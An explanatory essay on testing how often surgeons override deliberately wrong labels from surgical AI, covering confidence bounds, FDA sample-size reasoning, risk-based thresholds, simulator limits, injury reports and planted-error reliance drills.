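Suppose 15 surgeons each see one wrong label and all of them override it. The observed rate is 100%, but the true rate among all surgeons could be lower. If surgeons in general overrode 82% of wrong labels, all 15 in a group this size would still override theirs about one time in 20, since 0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05. A lower true rate would make this result even rarer, so about 82% is the *one-sided 95% lower confidence bound*. The maker can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is above about 82%, but not that it is above 90%.

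The same calculation gives the number of surgeons needed to demonstrate a higher rate when each sees one wrong label and nobody follows it:

| Override rate to demonstrate | Surgeons needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 |
| Above 90% | 29 |
| Above 95% | 59 |
| Above 99% | 299 |

These are minimum numbers, and a good device will usually fail a test that small. If the true override rate were 95%, there would be a 77% chance that at least one of 29 surgeons would follow the wrong label, in which case the maker would fail to demonstrate a rate above 90%.

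In the protocol for the gallbladder device, the surgeons see 60 wrong labels. If they override 54, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 79.5% to 96.2%, so the result does not establish a true rate of 90%. For the lower bound to exceed 90%, the surgeons would have to override at least 59 of the 60 labels (98%).

The choice of formula affects these intervals. Lewis and Sauro (2006), in *When 100% Really Isn't 100%*, warn against the method usually taught in elementary statistics courses. With fewer than 20 participants, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 65 to 85% of the time. After a perfect score, it gives a zero-width interval, even with only 15 surgeons. Lewis and Sauro recommend an adjusted formula for most usability work and an exact one when the real confidence must be at least as high as the stated confidence. A safety case for a surgical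 device seems clearly to require the exact method, which produced the interval of 79.5% to 96.2%.

If the maker ignores the interval and compares only the observed rate with the threshold, the result depends heavily on chance. With 15 surgeons and a threshold of 90%, at least 14 must override the wrong label for the device to pass. A device with a true override rate of 80% would pass about one time in six, and a device with a true rate of 95% would fail about as often.

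### Several labels, one surgeon

The interval for 54 of 60 is calculated as if the 60 responses were independent, but only 30 surgeons produced them. A surgeon who checks every duct will probably reject both wrong labels, and one who relies on the outline will probably accept both. Catching one error also makes a surgeon more alert to the next (the first-failure effect), which strengthens this pattern. A second response from the same surgeon therefore adds less information than a response from a new surgeon.

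Statisticians describe this similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 0 if a surgeon's two responses are no more alike than those of two strangers and 1 if they are always the same. As *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains for patients who share a medical practice, the effective sample size lies between the number of groups and the number of individual observations. Here, that means between 30 and 60. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the usual correction, which for this test becomes:

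> Design effect = 1 + (labels per surgeon − 1) × correlation
>
> Effective trials = labels shown ÷ design effect

With two wrong labels per surgeon and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.3. The 60 responses carry as much information as about 46 independent ones, and the interval around 90% widens to roughly 78 to 96%. The correction matters more for the false override rate because each surgeon sees eight correct labels. At the same correlation, the design effect is 3.1, and the 240 responses carry as much information as about 77 independent ones. The interval around an observed false override rate of 10% would be about 5 to 19%.

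The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the maker has no surgical experiment to estimate it from. A cautious maker could avoid relying on it by counting only each surgeon's first encounter with a wrong label. If all 30 surgeons override that label, the lower bound is just above 90%. A single failure lowers it to 85%.

Scenes create a similar problem. All 60 wrong labels in the protocol come from four scenes, each shown with the wrong label to 15 surgeons. If the junction of the ducts is easy to find in one scene, the task is easier for all 15. Even a correlation of 0.1 between responses to the same scene would give a design effect of 2.4, reducing the 60 responses to 25 effective trials. This matters if the maker wants to draw conclusions about difficult gallbladders beyond these four, in which case adding scenes would help more than showing the same ones to more surgeons.

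Researchers in surgical AI often overlook such dependence when they test the software itself. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 papers from a leading conference. Only one reported confidence intervals, and of the studies with several levels of data, such as many video frames from each patient, only 5% explicitly accounted for the dependence. Correcting for it in two sets of surgical recordings made the intervals 2.2 to 13.5 times wider. One recording can supply thousands of similar frames, so the correction is much larger there than for two wrong labels per surgeon.

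### Why the FDA accepts 15 participants

The FDA's minimum of 15 participants per user group is defensible because the test has a different purpose. In Appendix B of its 2016 guidance, the FDA explains that testers look for the part of the interface involved in an error and try to find out why the error happened. For that purpose, they need to see the error at least once. If each participant has the same chance p of making it, the probability that it appears among n participants is:

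> Chance of seeing the error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Israelski, in *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*, tabulates the results. For 15 participants they are:

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance that it appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 25% | 99% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

Guidance outside the United States uses the same reasoning. According to *Enhancing the Usability of Patient Monitoring Devices in Intensive Care Units*, the technical report that accompanies the international usability standard uses the example of a 25% error and recommends at least 15 participants for summative tests.

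The FDA took its minimum from Faulkner's test of real software users, *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), rather than relying on the formula alone. The formula assumes that the chance of an error is known, that it is the same for every user, and that finding one problem does not affect the chance of finding another. The agency says that none of these assumptions is true in practice.

This is a good argument when the aim is to find design faults. If one of 15 surgeons clips the wrong duct because the outline hides the duct's edge, the maker can redesign the outline without knowing whether 3% or 20% of surgeons would make the same mistake. The interviews also make the test more sensitive than the formula implies, because participants who make no error may still describe a difficulty that could lead someone else to make one.

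The argument applies less well to deliberately wrong labels. *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices* observes that nobody knows in advance how many usability problems a device has, so the main challenge is to judge how many remain undiscovered. With a wrong label, the testers planted the problem and know where it is. They still have to find out why surgeons follow it, and 15 participants may be enough for that, but they also need to know how often. If 5% of surgeons would follow the label, there is a 46% chance that none of the 15 does, and the maker might then record the risk as controlled.

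### Deriving a threshold from the risk to patients

A threshold of 90% sounds demanding, but nothing in the number itself makes it safe. The international standard on risk management for medical devices, ISO 14971, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For one severe harm, such as a bile duct injury, a maker can write the risk as:

> Injuries per operation = frequency of dangerous wrong labels × share not overridden × chance of harm when followed

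Suppose the gallbladder device labels the wrong duct in one operation in 100, and half of the surgeons who follow a wrong label injure the patient, while the others notice in time to remove the clip. The maker decides that wrong labels may lead to no more than one injury in 2,000 operations. Since 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005, surgeons may follow at most 10% of wrong labels, and the threshold is 90%. In general:

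> Threshold = 1 − tolerable injuries per operation ÷ (frequency of dangerous wrong labels × chance of harm when followed)

The required rate changes sharply with the accuracy of the software and with the limit the maker sets:

| Operations with a dangerous wrong label | Threshold if the limit is 1 injury in 2,000 | Threshold if the limit is 1 injury in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 95% | 99% |
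| 1 in 100 | 90% | 98% |
| 1 in 200 | 80% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 80% |

In the bottom row, the software meets the looser limit even if surgeons follow every wrong label, so the safety case no longer depends on surgeons catching errors. More accurate software can also greatly reduce the number of surgeons needed for the test. Under the stricter limit, a device that is wrong in one operation in 100 needs an override rate of 98%, which would take 149 surgeons with no failures to demonstrate. If the device is wrong in one operation in 1,000, 14 surgeons with no failures are enough. But the maker has to test the improved version, because surgeons may check a more accurate device less carefully.

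All the inputs are uncertain. If the software makes no dangerous mistake in 300 recorded operations, its true error rate could still be as high as one in 100. The chance of harm is even harder to measure, because nobody can let surgeons injure patients in a test. This difficulty is one reason the FDA prefers to decide which errors need attention by their severity. If following a wrong label always led to an injury, instead of half the time, the threshold in the main example would rise from 90% to 95%. The maker should therefore calculate the threshold with pessimistic values and report how much the result changes.

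The limit of one injury in 2,000 operations also needs a justification. Surgeons without the device cause major bile duct injuries in about 3 to 7 of every 2,000 operations, so one more would raise the rate by between a seventh and a third. Patients would be worse off unless the device prevented at least as many injuries as it caused.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 operations, 30 major injuries would occur without the device. The software would label the wrong duct in 100 of these operations, which tend to be difficult ones. If unaided surgeons clip the wrong duct in 10 of those 100, as in the invented results for the group without AI, and half of these clips cause major injury, then 5 of the 30 injuries occur in operations where the software would be wrong and 25 occur in the rest.

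If surgeons using the device override 80% of wrong labels, they follow the other 20 and cause ten injuries instead of the five they would have caused unaided. Correct labels would then have to prevent more than five of the other 25 injuries for patients to benefit overall. If surgeons override 90% of wrong labels, they cause five injuries after wrong labels, the same number as unaided, so patients benefit overall if correct labels prevent any injuries.

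Cosma and colleagues found no study in which such software had reduced bile duct injuries, so a maker cannot yet include a measured benefit in this calculation. Until it can, a sensible minimum threshold is the rate at which surgeons without AI avoid the wrong duct in the same scenes. If surgeons shown a wrong label avoid that duct at least as often, the label has not made those patients less safe. The maker would have to test enough surgeons to rule out a meaningful difference between the two rates, and would still have to check that the total number of injuries is tolerable.

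### Should acceptance depend on a number?

A numerical threshold holds a maker to a claim that others can check. If the maker assumes in its risk analysis that surgeons override 95% of wrong labels, a regulator can ask for a test large enough to support that figure. Hospitals could compare two devices if surgeons had tested both with the same wrong labels. A maker would also find it harder to explain away failures one at a time, for example by blaming each on unrealistic test conditions.

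The FDA uses numerical thresholds elsewhere, including in tests of whether consumers understand the labels of nonprescription medicines. Under its *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), the company sets a target in advance for each essential message, based on the clinical consequences of misunderstanding it. The study succeeds only if the lower limit of the two-sided 95% confidence interval is above the target. This is slightly stricter than the one-sided bound used above. With no failures, showing a rate above 90% takes 36 people instead of 29.

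Under the drug guidance, companies should also recruit enough people to have an 80 to 90% chance of success if the label is as good as they expect. By the same rules, the maker of the gallbladder device would need about 250 surgeons for an 80% chance of demonstrating an override rate above 90%, assuming the true rate was 95%. Recruiting 250 surgeons to spend hours on a simulator is much harder than recruiting 250 consumers to answer a questionnaire. The FDA also cautions that label studies do not predict how consumers will behave, so its drug thresholds apply only to how well consumers understand the label.

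According to Israelski, who directed human factors at the drug company AbbVie, numerical objectives fell out of favour for devices because some manufacturers "tried to game the system". They claimed to have beaten their objectives without explaining the risk from the failures observers had seen.

A threshold can also leave unclear whether testers required evidence of success or assumed it. In what Israelski calls the optimistic approach, testers assume that at least 90% of users succeed unless the results contradict it. In his example for tasks that are not critical to safety, testers can still accept the 90% objective when four of 15 participants fail, a success rate of only 73%. In the pessimistic approach, testers assume that the rate is below 90% until the results show otherwise, which he estimates takes more than 50 to 80 participants. Israelski defends the optimistic approach by arguing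 that earlier rounds of testing have already improved the design. This argument would apply to wrong labels only if those earlier rounds had included them.

Israelski considers qualitative criteria less burdensome for manufacturers, since a study with the statistical power of a clinical trial could require hundreds or thousands of participants. He thinks that questioning 45 to 90 participants extensively has a decent chance of revealing critical errors. Borsci, Macredie and colleagues describe a similar conflict between manufacturers' need to control costs and regulators' need for representative data in *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?*

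Caron, Vandewalle and colleagues, in *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer’s Perspective*, propose adding participants only while this reduces the expected loss from undetected errors by more than it costs to include them. They applied the method to a needle-free adrenaline injector. After 20 participants, the estimated optimal sample size was 100. They updated the estimate as more people took part, and after 90 participants further testing was no longer worth the cost. This gives a manufacturer a reason to test well beyond 15 participants, but the loss in the calculation is the manufacturer's own, and a patient whose bile duct might be cut could reasonably want a larger test.

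Large samples are possible if recruitment is convenient. The Ohio State researchers usually test 20 to 30 people, but they recruited 462 nursing students and nurses for their experiment by linking it to a course activity, according to Ohio State University. Device makers might similarly recruit surgeons at training courses, provided the attendees resemble the people who will use the device.

Critics also object that a cut-off is arbitrary. In the example with 60 wrong labels, the test succeeds if surgeons override 59 and fails if they override 58, although one surgeon's momentary lapse could account for the difference. A threshold derived from patient risk is still arbitrary, because someone has to decide how many injuries are tolerable. But deriving it this way makes that decision visible to surgeons, regulators and patients, who can then dispute it.

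A more serious danger is that the maker will design for the test. It could choose wrong labels that are unusually easy to recognise, or add warnings that make surgeons suspicious of everything. It could also repeat the test until the device passes. If the true override rate is 80%, a test with 15 surgeons has a one-in-six chance of producing an observed rate of at least 90%. If the maker makes a cosmetic change after each failure and tests again with new participants, the chance of passing at least once in four attempts is about 52%. An independent panel should therefore choose the wrong labels from the software's known errors, and the maker should report every summative test it has run.

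A single threshold can also hide poor results in the hardest conditions. In one comparison of software that outlines surgical instruments, Reinke and colleagues found that the median accuracy score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.36 lower when instruments crossed than overall. For the gallbladder device, inflamed tissue should have its own threshold, as should trainees if they form a separate user group. The FDA's drug guidance likewise requires success on every essential message when a label has several. Requiring success on every threshold makes the test harder to pass. If five independent thresholds each have a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five is only 59%.

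If a maker's safety case depends on a specific override rate, the maker needs to measure that rate and should use the lower confidence bound in its risk calculation. After 15 overrides in 15 trials, it should assume a rate of 82% rather than 100%. With the error rates used above, the device could then cause about one injury in 1,100 operations, which is more than the limit of one in 2,000. The maker can test more surgeons, improve the software or argue that the higher risk is acceptable. It should still investigate every failure, as the FDA asks.

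### Reading both rates together

Surgeons who reject every label would meet any override threshold, so the maker also has to set an upper limit for the false override rate. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke note that too little reliance on AI can harm patients as well as too much. The two rates can combine in four ways:

| Override rate | False override rate | Likely explanation | What the maker should check |
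|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Surgeons can tell wrong labels from correct ones | Whether they used the outline at all |
| High | High | Surgeons distrust the device in general | Whether correct labels still help them |
| Low | Low | Surgeons follow the outline or cannot see that it is wrong | What surgeons without AI did in the same scenes |
| Low | High | Surgeons reject labels for reasons unrelated to their accuracy | Whether they misunderstood the display |

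A high override rate with few false overrides is the best result, and it supports using the surgeon's check as a safeguard against the kinds of error tested. It does not prove that surgeons relied on the device sensibly, because skilled surgeons who ignored the screen would do just as well. If most participants ignored it, the device would be harmless in the test but of little use.

When both rates are high, surgeons avoid the dangerous errors but also reject many correct labels. Interface B, with its permanent warning, produced this pattern. It prevents ten followed errors in 10,000 operations, which means about five fewer injuries if half of those errors would have caused harm. B would lose this advantage if one in 600 of its 2,970 extra rejections of correct labels led to a comparable injury, for example because the surgeon dissected in a more dangerous place.

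Low rates of both kinds look like automation bias, but surgeons without AI may choose the wrong duct just as often. Whatever the cause, the maker cannot claim that the surgeon's check is an adequate safeguard. The device might still benefit patients if it mislabels rarely enough, but the safety case would then have to depend on the software's accuracy.

A low override rate combined with a high false override rate is the hardest result to explain. If surgeons reject 40% of wrong labels and 40% of correct ones, they are telling the two apart no better than chance. Some may have thought that the outline marked a structure to avoid, in which case a clearer label could solve the problem. Others may have been unable to interpret the simulated tissue, in which case a new test with the same scenes would have the same problem. The maker has to use the recordings and interviews to determine which explanation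 is right before it changes the device or the test.

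## Do results from simulation hold in the operating room?

The maker of the gallbladder device measures override rates on a simulator, but its safety case depends on how surgeons behave with real patients. In the test, two of every ten labels are wrong, no patient can be harmed, and surgeons know that observers are recording them. They first used the device about an hour earlier and work without their usual team. The maker may also change the software after the test. No published study appears to have compared override rates for surgical AI in the two settings. Most of the evidence on these differences therefore comes from other fields, and some of the differences are supported only by reasoning.

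### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even experts miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, showed this in a working hospital. Over nine months, they inserted 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the routine work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

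| | Routine work (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy mammograms wrongly reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

Chance could explain the difference in the second row, but not the difference in missed cancers. In routine work the radiologists missed 15 cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of these, so the signs of those seven were visible.

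Evans and colleagues explain that rarity mainly shifts the criterion, so people demand more evidence before they report something they seldom see. Applying the signal detection formulas to the rates above gives a criterion of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in routine work, which is consistent with this. But sensitivity also fell, from 1.79 to 1.37, so the shift may not be the whole explanation.

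In the earlier gallbladder example, surgeons using interface A overrode 80% of wrong labels and rejected 10% of correct ones. If their criterion rose as much as the radiologists' did and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would override only about 66% of wrong labels and reject about 4% of correct ones. The real change could be smaller, because judging one outlined duct differs from searching an image for a tumour.

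The radiologists in the laboratory also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. A simulator differs from an operating room in the same three ways, so the combined effect is relevant to surgeons even though nobody can tell how much each difference contributes. This suggests that a test will overstate the override rate.

Testers cannot make wrong labels as rare as they are in practice. If one label in 100 is wrong, a surgeon would need about 13 hours of eight-minute scenes to see a wrong one. In practice, a surgeon who removes two gallbladders a week would see one about every year. In the protocol, even the first wrong label follows only four to six correct ones.

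### Trust after months of use

Surgeons would probably check less after months of correct labels, so a test on the first day would again overstate the override rate. Long use might also weaken the skill that checking requires. The editorial *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) cites evidence that doctors performing colonoscopies found fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when they stopped using AI after a period of working with it. It is uncertain whether surgeons lose skill in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loss as plausible but not established in heart surgery.

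A device that makes frequent, obvious mistakes could have the opposite effect. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who routinely used FDA-cleared software that marks possible bleeding on head scans. Only 12 (18.5%) agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and two (3.1%) trusted the software when it conflicted with their own first impression. Surgeons who came to distrust a device in the same way might override more of its advice in practice than they did in the test, including correct advice.

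Four of the radiologists (6.2%) said that they examined a scan less thoroughly after the software had labelled it negative. This small share may be an underestimate, because complacent users might not notice their complacency or want to admit it. Del Gaizo and colleagues caution that the answers are perceptions and that nobody measured the radiologists' behaviour.

### Observers, patients, colleagues and updates

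Surgeons who know that observers are scoring them probably check more carefully than usual, which would raise the override rate in the test. The evidence for this is weak, since making pilots accountable had no significant effect in the study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers.

The absence of a patient could change the result in either direction. Velicki and colleagues write that simulators lack "fidelity of consequence", meaning that they do not fully reproduce the emotional pressure and ethical responsibility of a real operation. A surgeon who could injure someone has a stronger reason to check a label. But stopping a real operation may mean a longer anaesthetic or a second procedure, so participants in a simulator may reject more of both correct and incorrect labels than they would in practice.

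Surgeons in a simulator also have no lawsuit to fear. In a survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 21 radiologists (32.3%) felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI. But Hashimoto and colleagues point out that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty diagnostic software, so following the AI does not reliably protect them.

A real surgical team might catch errors that the surgeon misses, so the test might understate how often somebody stops a wrong label. But colleagues are not always attentive. *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* reports that at least one team member was actively distracted in 10.2% of time-outs, the pauses in which a team confirms details such as the patient's identity before the first incision.

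Two paediatric surgeons in Germany tested their teams by misstating a detail, such as an allergy or the side of the operation, in 120 time-outs. The teams challenged 54% of the errors. Anaesthetists made 64% of these challenges and surgical trainees 6%. In a gallbladder operation, a trainee who holds the camera can see the ducts clearly but may hesitate to contradict the surgeon, while the anaesthetist is usually watching something else.

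Software updates can unpredictably raise or lower the rate at which surgeons override incorrect advice, because they can change both the errors the software makes and how carefully surgeons look for them. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the FDA's *predetermined change control plan*, in which a maker sets out expected modifications in advance and then needs no new submission for each one. Patients can then benefit from improvements sooner, but some updates require no new human-factors data, so a measured override rate may describe a version that hospitals no longer use.

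On balance, a maker should expect surgeons to override an accurate device less often in practice than in a test. Evidence from clinical use does not yet show how large the drop is.

### Injury reports and the TruDi system

The best-known reports about AI in operating rooms concern TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. According to the Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, the FDA received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years before the device gained machine learning. Over about the next four years, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. The alleged injuries included a leak of the fluid that surrounds the brain, a puncture at the base of the skull and two strokes.

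That is about nine times as many reports a year, but it does not establish that the risk rose. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many operations involved TruDi. If surgeons had used it nine times as often, an unchanged risk per operation could have produced the same increase. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and many reports lack detail or have passages removed to protect trade secrets. The reports also do not show what would have happened in the same operations without AI.

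Integra LifeSciences, TruDi's current owner, argues that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. This is a fair objection to treating the reports as proof that the AI was at fault, but their gaps also mean they can't show that the AI is safe.

Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. One alleges that Acclarent, which sold TruDi at the time, set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits, and Reuters could not verify them, partly because a court order protects the supporting records.

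Even reviewing a report closely may not establish who or what failed. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the episodes, concluded that its device had missed only one, and told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. A human-factors tester would still investigate the display in such cases.

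The Reuters investigation found at least 1,401 reports across the FDA's full list of AI devices between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Recalls are firmer evidence than unconfirmed reports because they require a decision to correct or withdraw a product. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Early recalls suggest that evidence gathered before sale often misses problems, although a recall need not involve the AI or anyone's reliance on it.

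None of these sources can provide an override rate, because they leave out successful overrides. A surgeon who rejects a false label and completes the operation safely has no injury to report, so the manufacturer has to collect data on successful overrides itself.

### Reading an override log

The gallbladder device could record every outline it displays, and software could use the video to determine whether the surgeon clipped the outlined duct. The log would cover thousands of real operations at little cost. But it would not record which outlines were wrong, so a hospital could calculate only the share of all outlines that surgeons rejected. This figure combines rejections of wrong outlines with rejections of correct ones, so it could fall because surgeons rejected fewer correct outlines or because they accepted more wrong ones.

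Suppose surgeons reject 180 labels in the first 10,000 operations and 140 in the next 10,000. Two very different explanations fit:

| Per 10,000 operations | First period | Second period, if the AI improved | Second period, if surgeons checked less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong labels overridden | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Correct labels rejected | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| **Rejections in the log** | **180** | **140** | **140** |
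| Wrong labels followed | 20 | 10 | 40 |

Surgeons follow half as many wrong labels as before if the AI improved, but twice as many if they checked less, and the log is identical in both cases. Surgeons may instead have learned to recognise correct labels, so that they reject only 60 correct ones but still override 80 of 100 wrong ones. That would also produce 140 rejections, but the number of wrong labels followed would not change.

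To find out which explanation is right, experts have to identify the ducts on video without seeing the labels. They must include operations in which the surgeon accepted the label, because reviewing only the rejections would leave out every wrong label that a surgeon followed. The review takes a lot of work. If one label in 100 is wrong, 1,000 videos would contain about ten wrong labels. If surgeons overrode eight of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for the override rate would run from 44% to 97%.

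A maker could reduce the work by running a newer version of the software on the recordings and asking experts to review only the operations in which the two versions give different advice. This would miss any errors common to both versions.

Reviewers could also use video to detect a decline in checking before anyone follows a wrong label, by recording how often surgeons obtain the critical view of safety before they clip. If that share falls from 90% to 70% after a hospital adopts the device, surgeons are probably checking less, even if every label so far has been correct. Video is better than asking teams whether they performed the check, because people may record a step as done when they did only part of it. Surgical Safety Technologies, which sells recording systems for operating rooms, describes a study of 212 blood-vessel procedures in which researchers compared teams' safety checklist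 reports with video.

### Planting errors in routine work

Planted errors avoid the main weakness of a log, because the tester knows which advice is wrong. Airports use this method in *threat image projection*. An X-ray machine adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a real bag and records whether the security officer notices it. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message appears if the officer misses the image within a set time. Officers also receive a message when they detect a projected image or raise an alarm when the machine projected nothing.

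The planted images make threats appear more often, which should help officers stay alert. In laboratory luggage searches, however, frequent decoys helped people find a rare target only when the decoys and the target belonged to the same category. False outlines on the liver might therefore do little to help surgeons notice a false outline on the common bile duct.

Planted threats also have to look real for the scores to be valid. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000), a report for the US aviation regulator, describes a plan to compare officers' hits, misses and false alarms on projected threats with those on real ones. A surgical version would need a similar comparison between planted outlines and the software's own mistakes.

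Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting errors in AI advice across many kinds of work. In a *reliance drill*, an organisation secretly makes an AI system perform worse, to see whether people follow its advice on problems they would solve better alone. They compare the drill to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. An organisation would proceed in five steps:

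1. Choose a mistake that matters but is not too obvious.
2. Assess the risk, including whether someone can stop the drill before it causes harm.
3. Run the drill.
4. Check for harm and correct any that occurred.
5. Help people who relied too much on the AI, starting with a simple warning and moving to training if necessary.

One example from Hunter and colleagues is an AI assistant that drafts doctors' emails to patients. In a drill, a hospital could insert a medical error into a draft and, in principle, stop the email before it reaches the patient. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make staff anxious, lead them to distrust correct advice or prompt them to switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. They recommend a debriefing after each drill. The proposal still needs evidence that drills reduce over-reliance enough to justify these risks.

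Deliberately showing a surgeon a false outline during a real gallbladder operation would be much more dangerous than putting a false sentence in a draft email. Hunter and colleagues advise particular caution where decisions are irreversible, time is short or there are few safeguards, and they would move the riskiest drills to a training environment. Surgery can meet all three conditions. An observer might have only seconds to intervene before the surgeon cut the duct, and the patient would bear the risk of a test meant to assess the surgeon.

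Planting errors around real patients can be acceptable. The German surgeons had the parents' consent, and the ethics committee required them to correct every misstatement before going on. The misstatements came before the first incision, so an unnoticed error could not yet cause injury. A planted error in a joint replacement plan might meet the same standard if the software blocked the altered plan from being sent to the robot. There is no comparable way to stop a surgeon who is already holding the clip applier from acting on a false outline.

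Evans and colleagues could plant mammograms safely because the images carried fictitious names and no patient was waiting for the result. They suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine audits. For the gallbladder device, a hospital could add false outlines to recorded operations and have surgeons assess the recordings between cases. This would test whether surgeons recognize incorrect advice during a normal working day, but not whether they override it.

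Vaishya and Vaish propose periodic "AI-off" assessments, in which trainees make a judgement without AI and then compare it with the system's advice. These assessments are easier to justify than planted errors and would reveal a loss of skill. But a surgeon who identifies the duct correctly with the screen off might still follow a false outline when it is on. Switching the device off in some real operations is acceptable only if the surgeon knows it is off, because a surgeon who expects a warning may stop looking for the danger.

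Velicki and colleagues recommend including incorrect prompts in simulator training. A hospital that did this every six months, with the same surgeons and scenes of similar difficulty, could see whether their override rate fell as they became used to the device. The simulator would still lack a patient and a full team, but those differences would change little between sessions, so the trend would be more trustworthy than any single result. Some sessions should contain no wrong labels, or surgeons will learn to expect one every time.
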